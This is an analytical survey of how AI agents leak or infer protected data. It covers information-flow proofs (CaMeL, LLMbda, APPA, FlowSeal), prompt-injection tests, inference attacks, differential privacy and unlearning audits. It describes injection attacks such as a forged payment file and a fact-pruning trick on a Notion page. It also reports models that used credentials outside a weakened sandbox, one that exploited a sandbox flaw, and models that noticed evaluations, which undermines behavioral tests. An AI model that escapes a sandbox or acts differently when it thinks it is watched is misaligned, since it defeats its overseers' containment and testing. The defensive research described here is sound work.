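| `if b: send_email(...)` | The email goes out | No email |

In both cases b ends up public, and its value matches the secret exactly. The problem in the left-hand column arises because the program skips the second step. Its decision to leave b unchanged depends on the letters, but a monitor that reacts only to assignments misses this because no assignment occurs. Researchers have known about this pattern since the 1970s.

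LLMbda avoids it by stopping any program that tries to change a public conversation with the model inside a branch that depends on a secret. For example, if a program tries to add a message to that conversation only when the letters mention cancer, the interpreter halts.

The second leak is outside CaMeL's interpreter. When a program fails, an ordinary Python loop has the planning model write a new one and runs it, and this loop carries no labels. Whether the policy check blocks a program can depend on a secret. For example, a program might try something forbidden only if the first binary digit of a PIN is 1, so whether it is blocked reveals that digit. Later attempts can test the other digits, and 14 attempts are enough for a four-digit PIN because it has 10,000 possible values, which is fewer than 2¹⁴. CaMeL censors the error messages it passes on, but there is no formal guarantee that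 this stops the leak.

These two examples show that CaMeL doesn't prevent leaks in every program. They don't show how often it leaks in practice, because both leaks need a program with a particular structure, and CaMeL's planning model writes its programs without reading untrusted text. An auditor would have trouble finding such faults by inspection. For example, Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into fixed text.

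### What the LLMbda theorem covers

The theorem concerns two runs of LLMbda whose inputs differ only in data the observer isn't allowed to see. If both runs always finish, everything the observer can see at the end, including the public results and the public part of the conversation, has the same probability in each. LLMbda then meets the exact form of probabilistic noninterference. If a run might not finish, the probabilities can differ, but only because of that possibility. This weaker guarantee is called termination-insensitive noninterference.

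If d and d′ are the probabilities that the two runs fail to finish, the total variation distance between their visible results is at most

(d + d′) / 2

For example, if 4% of runs stop early when the letters contain the diagnosis and 2% when they don't, the distance is at most 0.03.

A refusal by the policy check counts as a run that doesn't finish, and the theorem doesn't rule out leaks through such runs. An employer who expects a reply and gets none may learn something from the silence. One run usually reveals at most one bit this way, but if software outside LLMbda restarts the agent after each failure, the bits can add up, as they do in CaMeL. Garby and colleagues avoid an outside loop in their test agent, Randori. It writes and repairs its program in a practice phase with artificial data, and uses the real data only once the program works.

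The theorem holds for every program in the language, including code that the language model writes during the run, even if the model disobeys instructions or is malicious. A related theorem covers endorsement, in which a program marks text from an outside file as trusted. Even if an attacker controls that text, endorsing it cannot turn secret data into public data.

Garby and colleagues wrote the proofs in Lean, a language whose software checks every step of a proof. They also wrote the interpreter in Lean and proved that it behaves as the theory describes, which deals with the problem Goguen and Meseguer raised, that the running code must match the design. In LLMbda, the proofs are about the program that calls the language model.

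The proofs still rest on assumptions about everything outside that program:

- **Replies.** The model's reply must depend only on the conversation it receives, plus chance. A model service that secretly carried notes from one customer's conversation to another's would break this assumption.
- **Labels.** The developer has to label each data source correctly and put a check on each sensitive tool. If the developer labels the letters as public, the interpreter will let them out.
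- **Tools.** The theory treats all data sources as part of the program. The bank accounts and files in the tests are simulations written in LLMbda, and real services could behave differently.
- **Observations.** The observer sees results and messages but no clock, so response times like those that expose a shared prompt cache are outside the theorem.

### The price of checking in a banking test

Garby and colleagues tested Randori on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They combined 16 user tasks with 9 attacks and ran each of the 144 pairs three times with each of three models, for 1,296 attacked runs. They also reran CaMeL on two of the models, with its policy checks on and off. Some of CaMeL's attacked runs did not complete.

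| System | Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori, checks on | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
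| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

CaMeL completed about half as many tasks with its checks on. Randori did about as well as CaMeL did with its checks off, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies and its programs may endorse untrusted data. Without endorsement, Randori's score fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5.

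Both successful attacks on Randori involved the same user task and the same attack. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent endorsed the file, as the task required. No label can distinguish a genuine payment request from a forged one in the same file, and refusing to endorse the file would block the genuine payment too.

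The test also shows that attack counts are weak evidence about a label system. With CaMeL's checks off, only 5 of 622 attacks succeeded, so a verifier who saw only the attack results could hardly have told whether the checks were running. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool or file that the plan for the user's task would not normally use, so it usually fails without any label check. The only two successes among these pairs came from the task in which CaMeL wrote a branch for every tool. The remaining 47 pairs are the main test of the labels. Even if every attack on those pairs failed in three runs each, the result would be compatible with a success rate of up to 7.6%, because repeated runs of one pair aren't independent evidence.

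Nearly all of this concerns outsiders who try to take control of an agent. The banking test does not measure whether an assistant reveals the diagnosis without being attacked. The theorem covers that case, provided the labels are right.

### Reading the letters in a separate branch

Reading one restricted document can block most of an agent's later work. Kravchenko and colleagues address this with a system called APPA, which lets the agent open a temporary branch, a copy of the conversation so far, and read the document there. The branch's label becomes more restrictive, while the main conversation keeps its own label. When the branch closes, its transcript disappears and only an approved result returns to the main conversation. The branch must start with the main conversation's label, because a branch with a fresh label could send out secrets that the agent had already read.

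The agent fixes the format of the result before the branch reads anything. APPA allows yes-or-no answers, numbers within a set range and choices from a closed list, but no free text. If the agent opens a branch to choose one of 20 meeting slots, the answer can carry at most about 4.3 bits (log₂ 20). Ten such answers could carry about 43 bits, more than enough to encode three four-digit PINs.

The format limits how much information gets out, but Kravchenko and colleagues stress that a compromised branch can return a false answer in the right format, and that passing the format check doesn't by itself declassify the answer. The operator has to decide that the employer may learn the slot. Closing a branch also doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as sending an email.

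In 1,320 test runs with APPA's protections on, no attack succeeded. Under permissive versions of the policies, 30% to 40% of the attacks on simulated office work succeeded against the same models, so the attacks could work. By the 3/n rule, the success rate would be below about 0.23% if the runs were independent, but they reuse 44 task designs. If each design counts as one trial, the bound is nearly 7%.

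The branches matter more for usefulness than for security. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent completed 88% of the office tasks with all of APPA's features and 56.5% without branches, and no attack succeeded in either case. Kravchenko and colleagues prove that authorizations don't carry over from one action to another and that a branch can't change the main conversation's label while it runs. They say these proofs don't establish general noninterference, because operators can approve exceptions.

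### When a model decides what may be released

A closed list of formats is not enough for free text, so a person or model has to judge whether a message reveals the diagnosis. FlowSeal, described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), uses a language model to make this judgment outside the conversation.

The software keeps a register of sensitive records, their owners and the people who may receive them. It intercepts every tool call and logs which records the agent reads. When the agent tries to write to an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns either SAFE or BLOCKED. The agent can't skip this check, and the person making the request can't persuade the checker to allow a disclosure, because it receives only the records and the text.

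Shim and colleagues prove that no protected information reaches an unauthorized recipient unless the checker makes a mistake. As with the bound for a filter that removes a secret before the model runs, the verifier has to measure one error rate instead of trusting the whole agent.

One attack makes the agent reveal facts without writing them. The attacker fills a shared page in Notion, an online workspace, with true and invented facts about a patient, then asks the agent to clean up the page by deleting entries that don't match its records, which leaves only the true ones. In a small test with live Gmail and Notion accounts, this attack extracted 34.7% of the sensitive facts from an agent protected by PrivacyChecker, an existing defense that advises the agent but can't block it. With FlowSeal, it extracted none.

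That test counted a fact as leaked only if it appeared word for word in something the agent wrote to Notion. In a larger simulation with 105 scenarios, each run three times, the same attack extracted 2.3% of the facts despite FlowSeal. Finding no leaks in the smaller test is therefore a good result, but it doesn't show that the checker never fails.

In further simulations, FlowSeal's performance depended heavily on its checker. Under an attack that presents the request as joint work on a document, FlowSeal leaked 0.5% of the facts. It leaked 24.9% with a checker that approved everything and 1.3% with one that blocked everything. With the checker that blocked everything, however, the agent completed none of its legitimate tasks, compared with 72.4% for the normal version. FlowSeal was overcautious when the owner was willing to share. Its agent passed on 32.7% of the records it was supposed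 to deliver, while agents with four other defenses passed on 61% to 86%. The difference was mostly because the FlowSeal agent asked for consent less often.

The checker evaluates one message at a time. Shim and colleagues expect that an attacker could split a fact across several messages that each look harmless, but they did not test this.

### What a rate of misbehavior can support

A proof like LLMbda's covers what any model can do through the channels included in the analysis. Developers also measure how often a particular model tries to cross a boundary, usually by running it in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, accounts and networks a program can reach.

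In November 2026 Anthropic published results from testing Claude Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

These rates are useful for comparing models on the same scenarios. A few dozen scenarios per model would be enough to detect the gap between 39% and 3.1%. Reliably telling 3.1% from 3.3% would take more than 100,000 per model, so the figures are no reason to prefer Mythos 5.2 to Opus 5.5. They also can't show that a sandbox contains either model. Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose, so the test measures what a model does when there is a gap, not how likely a real sandbox is to have one.

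An agent with a 3.1% violation rate would have a 96% chance of at least one violation across 100 independent situations like those in the test. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, but it shows that the sandbox's boundary failed, regardless of the model's average violation rate.

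Behavioral tests have a further weakness if the model can tell that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this, and it might have behaved the same way if the possibility hadn't occurred to it. But tests like these give very little evidence about how a model behaves when it suspects nothing.

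Let a be the share of cases in which the model suspects a test, r₁ its rate of violations in those cases and r₀ its rate in the others. The observed rate is

r = a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

The institute's figure comes from a different test, but suppose that a was also 0.96 in Anthropic's sandbox. An observed rate of 3.1% could mean that the model violates the boundary 3.1% of the time whether or not it suspects a test, or that it never does so when it suspects a test and does so 78% of the time when it doesn't. Suspicion might also raise the rate, if the model assumes the credentials are fake.

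A tester could directly compare cases with and without suspicion of a test, but only about 40 of 1,000 scenarios would be without it, and a model may suspect a test without writing that down. This difficulty affects only claims that depend on what the model chooses to do. LLMbda's interpreter applies the same check to a forbidden message whether or not the model suspects a test.

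## Withheld facts that an agent can infer from permitted ones

Label checks like LLMbda's track data from its source to its recipient. They can keep every letter from the clinic away from the employer and still let the employer's assistant read the shared calendar, travel claims and shift plan. If those records together imply what the letters contain, the assistant can infer the protected fact without reading anything the checks forbid.

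Database researchers call this the inference problem. Suppose a payroll system gives salary totals for groups but never shows an individual salary. If ten employees earn a total of €520,000 and nine of them earn a total of €466,000, the tenth earns €54,000.

A two-run test of noninterference can't detect this because fixing both totals leaves only one possible value for the tenth salary, so there is no second run to compare. The mistake was permitting both totals, and the definition of noninterference takes that decision as given.

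### Why limits must cover sets of answers

An obvious remedy is a minimum group size. In *The Tracker* (1979), Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz showed how to get around it. Suppose a database of 100 employees refuses any total that covers fewer than 10 or more than 90 people, and someone wants to know Ana's salary. They pick a convenient group, such as the 40 people who work on the second floor, and ask for four totals:

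salary of Ana = total(Ana or second floor) + total(Ana or elsewhere) − total(second floor) − total(elsewhere)

The first two totals together count Ana twice and everyone else once. The last two together count everyone once, so subtracting them leaves Ana's salary. Every total covers between 40 and 61 people. The questioner doesn't need to know which floor Ana works on. The second floor is the tracker, and it also works for any other employee. Any group of 20 to 80 people in this database could serve as the tracker.

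An observer can also infer withheld facts from inexact answers, as Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003). Their database holds one yes-or-no fact about each of n people and reports how many people in a group have a "yes", with an error of at most E. An observer who has an answer for every possible group can look for a table of facts that fits all the answers to within E. Any such table is wrong about at most 4E people. The people it wrongly marks "yes" form one of the groups. Their true count is zero, so the database's answer for that group is at most E. The table's count is within E of that answer, so the group has at most 2E members. The same argument covers the people wrongly marked "no". With 1,000 people and errors of up to 25, the observer is right about at least 900.

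Nobody can ask about every group of 1,000 people, but Dinur and Nissim also proved that about n(log n)² random questions can recover almost all of a table of n people if the errors in the answers are well below √n. For 10,000 people, √n is 100, so the errors have to approach 1% of the table's size to offer much protection.

A limit therefore has to apply to all the answers a person has received. It also has to cover what colleagues can work out together, because if one asks for the total of ten salaries and another asks for the total of nine of them, they can subtract to find the tenth.

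### Agents with several permitted sources

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies this lesson to agents. A personal assistant that is allowed to read a calendar, locations, emails and contacts can infer relationships that no single tool discloses, even if each tool has the narrowest possible permissions. The older remedies of auditing queries and adding noise can't be applied directly, because an agent combines free text from many changing sources instead of totals from one fixed table.

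*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) formalizes the question of whether the person querying an agent has permission to know f(d₁, …, dⱼ), the result of combining data d₁ to dⱼ that the agent is permitted to read. Here f is a neural network whose behavior nobody has specified, and the agent may choose its sources as it goes, so no one can list the possible results beforehand. The paper calls the general problem unsolved. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) provides evidence that the problem also arises in practice. It reports that agents identified people by combining clues that did not identify anyone on their own, and that safeguards against this could also make the agents less useful.

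*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) measured how well models can recognize a harmful combination of facts. Several agents each held one harmless table, such as one linking customer numbers to names or one linking customer numbers to purchases, and a questioning agent had to combine their answers. The 119 scenarios included both sensitive and harmless conclusions, so a defense that refused everything would have scored badly.

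When the answering agents only reasoned step by step about each question, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 31% to 39% of the sensitive questions. When they also had to estimate what the questioner already knew and wanted, models refused 89% to 97%, but the questioner completed 53% to 62% of the harmless tasks, down from between 64% and 76%. A third method, which pooled the agents' records of past questions and let any one agent veto an answer, refused 86% to 90% of sensitive questions and kept harmless success at 66% to 70%. This resembles the older idea of auditing the whole set of answers, except that a model makes the judgment and still lets through at least one sensitive question in ten. Patil and colleagues gave the questioner a correct plan for combining the answers, so the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would find such a plan unaided.

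A benchmark built to measure usefulness gives some idea of what such inferences involve. For *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a fictional company and asked agents about facts that its records imply but no document states. In one case, the contract record shows that a customer is owed no discount for poor service, but on a recorded call a salesperson promises a discount of five percentage points for each month in which the customer opened an urgent support ticket, up to 15. The agent has to find the call, count the months in the ticket system and conclude that the discount is 15%.

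The best of 12 agents answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts, while four of the six models never got more than 6 right. On the two hardest questions, the agents together succeeded once in 84 attempts. These results come from eight questions about one company, chosen so that the obvious answer is wrong. They suggest that a clean result often reflects the limits of the tested agent, and that a stronger agent with the same permissions might succeed.

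A new tool can have the same effect. On 27 other questions, whose rules were all written down, GPT-6 Astra answered 8 correctly when it couldn't run code and 24 when it could. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 1 to 22. The agents had access to the same company systems in both cases. A verifier who tested only agents that couldn't run code would have badly underestimated what an agent could infer from those systems.

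### Facts that no training document states

A model can also combine clues during training, even if they never appear together in one context window. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes real reasoning when none of that reasoning is in the context window. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known demonstration, tested whether deleting every statement of a fact from the training data would keep a model from learning it.

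The researchers gave five cities, including Paris and Tokyo, meaningless names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short examples per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known city. A single distance only places the city on a circle around the known one, so several are needed to locate it. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometers away, so no example revealed the location by naming a nearby city. The researchers also added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorized.

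When asked afterwards which city the name stood for, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average, with no examples in the context and no written reasoning. A model that had learned the five cities but not which name stood for which would be right about 20% of the time. In multiple-choice questions about typical food, with dishes from neighboring countries as the wrong answers, the models gave the right dish a probability of 57%.

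Another task shows that models can pick up a fact from training examples that each reveal very little about it. The researchers trained models on examples that each contained one flip of a biased coin, which landed heads 70% of the time for some models and 80% for others. Telling these coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models were poor at stating the bias, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. This difference let the researchers identify which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all eight versions of GPT-4.

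Models struggled to describe more complicated mathematical functions. They also did poorly, though better than the baseline, when the training data gave the hidden pattern no name. Treutlein and colleagues built narrow datasets for these tests and thought the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in settings that matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both models.

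Putting the same examples in the context window didn't work as well as training on them. With up to 200 examples in its context and no written reasoning, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities. A verifier therefore can't rely on showing a model a sample of documents to find out what it could learn from training on the full set.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models on invented facts. To answer a question, the models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew, but they couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could work out which invented chatbot had produced some sample replies, while GPT-4o mini couldn't. The models in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) learned a secret word that never appeared in their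 training data.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt tested newer models on facts they had learned in training, with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning first.

| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
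| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on two-step questions from 46% to 60%, so testing with a plain prompt can understate a model's ability to combine facts. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off. Greenblatt marked answers with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some of the remaining answers involved hidden reasoning.

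*Generalization or Hallucination* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a single mechanism, which links associated concepts, produces both the valid and the false inferences that models draw from new facts. A test must therefore count wrong answers as well as right ones, since an agent that confidently names a city for every code will sometimes name the right one.

### Harm that builds up across sessions

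The clues may also come from different conversations or pass through different companies. *Beyond Disclosure* (KC, Neekhra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal definition of compositional privacy harm. Under this definition, each step must be lawful by itself, the harm must depend on every step, and the outcome must break the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information.

Their example is a cancer survivor in a country where the law allows people not to declare a past diagnosis to insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return. Later, the chatbot helps them with an insurance questionnaire. It draws on its memory to draft answers that never mention cancer but refer to regular hospital visits and a "health-related" career break. The insurer's software, which has no access to the chatbot, then rates the applicant as a higher risk.

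The paper is a legal argument without experiments, and its first condition is open to dispute. One objection is that the chatbot's second step already breaks the rule against using data for incompatible purposes. KC and colleagues answer that a declared purpose of "personalised assistance" would cover it. The second step also looks like an ordinary failure of a memory partition, and they agree that a chatbot limited to notes from similar situations would not have dropped the hints. The insurer's step, however, is pure inference from an application the survivor submitted. A verifier could expose the chain by running it with and without the first conversation and comparing the insurer's ratings, but this would require both companies' systems, and neither company has both.

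*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed 970 conversations of up to 20 turns and recorded when an agent first disclosed a protected value. Of 311 first disclosures in the agents' messages and other behavior, 188 came between the first and third turns, and the study found no evidence of a steady build-up. It did not count what an observer could infer without a disclosure. However, agents disclosed a protected value in 25.9% of the turns that asked them to confirm something, compared with 0.9% to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. This matters for inference because someone who has inferred a likely answer needs only a confirmation.

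*Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) accounts for inference by giving the agent's whole accumulated record to a language model and counting how many of 24 facts about the user the model gets right.

### Comparing the agent with and without chosen records

A test for inference needs the agent's accuracy on the withheld fact under different sets of permitted records. Suppose a company wants to keep the venue of its summer outing secret from the staff, whose assistant can read the coach timetable, the packing list and many other files. The results might look like this:

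| Records available | Agent names the venue |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| All permitted records | 80% |
| All except the timetable | 78% |
| All except the packing list | 79% |
| All except both | 12% |

The first row measures how well the agent does with general knowledge alone, since it may guess the lake where everyone goes. The permitted records add 70 percentage points. Removing one record at a time would suggest that neither the timetable nor the packing list matters, because either is enough on its own. The salary totals are the opposite case, since neither reveals much without the other, and a verifier who adds records one at a time would miss that leak.

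One outing provides little evidence, because the agent either knows the venue or doesn't. The verifier needs many versions with different venues and matching records. It could make them with a generator like Era by Eon's, which produces a new company and new answers from each random seed. If the share of versions in which the agent knows the venue rose from 10% to 80%, the change would be obvious after a few dozen versions. Reliably detecting a rise from 10% to 12% would take almost 4,000 versions per condition.

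Twenty records can be combined in about a million ways, and 40 in about a trillion. Even counting only pairs, 1,000 records have 499,500 combinations. For an ideal reasoner, one test with all the records would be enough, since extra information never makes its guesses worse. Real agents overlook things in large collections, so an agent may fail to infer a withheld fact when it has every record, but succeed when a search happens to return the right two. If the agent can also search the web, the verifier can't list everything it might combine.

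When the clues are in the training data, testing each combination of them requires training another model. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes a small version of such a test. The researchers deleted selected training examples, retrained the model with eight random seeds and measured how much its accuracy fell on 50 facts. Models retrained without deletions got 86% of these facts right on average. Accuracy on unrelated kinds of facts changed by at most four points, so general damage to the model does not explain the drop. The researchers had a list of the 11,522 examples that state the 50 facts, but nobody has such a list for a withheld fact that the data only implies.

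### What differential privacy limits

Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits what a whole set of answers can reveal about one record without testing any combinations. Let D and D′ be two databases that differ only in one person's record. A randomized procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

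P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^λ · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

Researchers usually write λ as ε, but λ limits a ratio of probabilities, unlike the ε that bounds total variation distance. The smaller λ is, the less the output depends on any one person.

The system can add random noise to salary totals. If no salary exceeds €100,000 and λ is 1, the standard method adds noise that averages €100,000 in size. Someone who subtracts the noisy total for nine people from the noisy total for ten will get the tenth person's salary wrong by about €150,000 on average. This noise makes a total for ten people useless, but it is only about 0.02% of the total for 10,000 people with the same average salary.

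The limits for separate answers add up. Ten answers with λ = 0.1 have a combined λ of at most 1, and fifty have at most 5, which allows a ratio of 148. To keep the limit meaningful, a system must eventually stop answering. This restricts the whole set of answers, which a minimum group size does not do. The guarantee also holds whatever else the observer knows. If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that Ana's record is in the database, an output with λ = 1 can raise that to at most about 23%.

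Differential privacy does not limit what people can infer from general patterns. If the published figures show that every engineer in grade 4 earns about €54,000, anyone who knows that Ana is a grade 4 engineer learns roughly what Ana earns. They would have learned this even if Ana's record had been left out, so the differential privacy guarantee still holds.

The guarantee also weakens when a fact is spread over many records. If 30 records point to the venue of the outing, the limit for all of them together is e^(30λ), or about 20 when λ is 0.1. For the roughly 5,000 examples about each city in *Connecting the Dots*, the same λ gives e^500, which is effectively no limit. Training with that guarantee would hide whether the data included any one distance, but the model could still learn that City 50337 is Paris. A developer could treat all the examples about one city as a single record, but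 a small λ would then prevent the model from learning much about any city.

Differential privacy's guarantee covers only what passes through the randomized procedure. An assistant that schedules meetings needs the exact times in the calendar, so the developer can't add noise to them, and the guarantee doesn't limit what the assistant infers from those entries.

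## Knowledge removed from a trained model

If the developer fine-tuned the medical assistant on the person's letters, the assistant can reveal the diagnosis without reading them. The developer can't delete the diagnosis as a separate record, because it is stored in the same weights as everything else the model learned. The surest remedy is to train a new model from scratch without the letters. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), defines ideal unlearning as making the original model behave just like this data-filtered model. Few developers can afford to retrain a large model for every request, so most unlearning methods instead adjust the finished model with brief further training. The data or knowledge they try to remove is called the forget set.

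### Pushing outputs away and scrambling representations

Ordinary training raises the probability that the model gives to each next token of a text. Gradient ascent does the opposite on the forget set. Each step changes the weights so that, for example, "lymphoma" becomes less likely after "the biopsy showed". A probability can always fall further towards zero, so the procedure has no natural stopping point and can ruin the model. Developers therefore add a retain set of text that the model should still handle well, and minimize

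log P(forget text) − λ · log P(retain text)

where λ sets the weight of the second goal. A variant called negative preference optimization, or NPO, drives the model away from the forget set much more gradually.

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works inside the network. As the model reads a text, each layer produces a hidden state h for every token, a list of numbers that later layers build on. RMU picks a random direction u and trains the model to minimize

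‖h − c·u‖²

on the forget set, where c sets the size of the target. Passages about the removed subject then all produce similar, meaningless hidden states, which leave the later layers little to work with. A second term keeps the hidden states for other text close to what they were.

Ren and colleagues class gradient ascent as an attempt to remove knowledge and RMU as suppression, after which the model may still encode the data. But they describe growing evidence that methods meant to remove knowledge often only suppress it.

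A model can score very well on tests of forgetting while keeping everything it was meant to forget. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) presents a method for making models forget and tests it on several standard benchmarks. On TOFU, which asks about invented authors, the method beat the strongest rival's overall score by 6% on average, and a judge model found almost no leakage. But the method makes all its changes in adapters, small add-on matrices with about 0.2% as many weights as the model itself. The original weights don't change, so switching off the adapters restores the original model, including the knowledge that seemed to be gone. The paper counts this as a practical advantage.

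### Why a low score is ambiguous

A model that fails questions about the data it was meant to forget may have lost the knowledge, may be withholding it, or may have become worse at answering anything. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives examples of misleading scores. After gradient ascent, one model's answers degenerated into lists of words, such as "always" repeated over and over. In other cases the model rephrased the sensitive answer, which lowered a score based on matching words even though the answer still revealed the information.

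Rewording questions can expose simple withholding. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examined a public model whose developers had tried to make it forget the world of Harry Potter. In a chat format, the model revealed all the supposedly forgotten information when the researchers paraphrased their prompts by hand.

Other methods hide knowledge more thoroughly but still leave much of the network as it was. *PrivUn* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 ways of unlearning personal details, such as those in emails from the energy company Enron. Most mainly changed the final layers and left the middle layers largely unchanged. A verifier with the weights can look for traces of the knowledge in the middle layers, or train the model a little further and see what returns.

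### Retraining on some facts to test others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition that applies noninterference to the weights. Suppose a model has to forget whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949 and everything else had stayed the same, the weights after unlearning should not be predictably different. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights U(θ) and the answer Y should be zero:

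I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so they proposed a relearning test that estimates it:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Divide them at random into a large group T and a small group V.
3. Unlearn both groups.
4. Retrain the model on T only.
5. Measure its accuracy on V.

The retraining data doesn't include the facts in V, and the facts in T don't imply them. If the model can answer questions about V only after retraining, the answers must already have been in its weights. Retraining on T only reversed the suppression that unlearning had applied to both groups.

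In the experiments, T had 628 facts and V had 157. The main model was Llama 3 8B, and the methods were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The researchers unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so the model couldn't pass by forgetting only one format. For knowledge from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept general performance within 5% of the original. The recovery rate is

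(accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining)

A model that has lost all of the knowledge still gets about 25% of four-choice questions right by guessing, so this ratio doesn't start at zero. If the original model scores 70%, complete removal would give a recovery rate of 36%, and a rate of 88% would mean that the model kept about 81% of its advantage over guessing.

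Even unlearning aggressive enough to severely damage a model's other knowledge doesn't guarantee that the targeted knowledge is gone. When RMU was set so strong that accuracy on the retained subjects fell to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the unlearned material.

The results were better for invented birthdays added by fine-tuning. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, their accuracy on V was below 35% too. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after retraining, so those two methods may have left little or nothing to recover. This is mildly encouraging for the person whose letters entered the model through fine-tuning, but it rests on one dataset. The difference also means that tests on freshly added facts can make a method look better than it would on knowledge from the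 original training.

A model can pass this test and still contain the facts. If each fact is hidden in a different part of the network, restoring the facts in T may not restore those in V. The test also needs independent facts, and a skill such as programming doesn't divide into independent pieces. This limits what the test can show about dangerous capabilities, which involve skills as well as facts.

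### Resistance or collapse

If retraining brings nothing back, the model may have lost the knowledge, may never have stopped showing it, or may be too damaged to use it. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, propose a way to tell these cases apart. They compare the model before and after unlearning on three kinds of text: text it was meant to forget (the forget set), closely related text it should still handle, and general text from Wikipedia. For each kind, they measure how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in each weight, and by what percentage this pattern has changed.

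One study tried 12 methods of removing knowledge from Llama 3.1 8B, using WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity. It then retrained the resulting models with a fixed budget.

| Method | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained on hazardous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Three methods that barely changed the model | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU | 0.2% | 27.4 points |
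| Adaptive-RMU, a variant | 0.5% | 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent, with and without a retain set | 11.4–15.3% | At most 1.2 points |

The first and last rows look equally resistant only if the last column is read alone. The three methods in the first row had hardly lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions, so there was little to regain. Gradient ascent had lowered it to the level of guessing, but the large shift on ordinary text suggests that it had also badly damaged the model's general abilities. RMU caused almost no shift on ordinary text, but it lost much of its effect after brief retraining.

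The first row shows that the same retraining taught almost nothing new to models that unlearning had left intact, so most of the 27 points RMU regained probably came from old knowledge.

RMU cut accuracy on the hazardous questions by 48% relative to the original model, but it also cut accuracy on harmless questions in neighboring subjects, such as virology and computer security, by 28%. A test that compared hazardous questions only with general knowledge would have missed much of the damage to these neighboring subjects.

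Sensitivity can help with diagnosis, but it doesn't show whether knowledge is gone, because a large shift can come from removing the knowledge, suppressing it or rerouting it through other weights. Ataee and Triantafillou also found that the same method could fall into different classes on different models, so a developer can't rely on a result from someone else's model.

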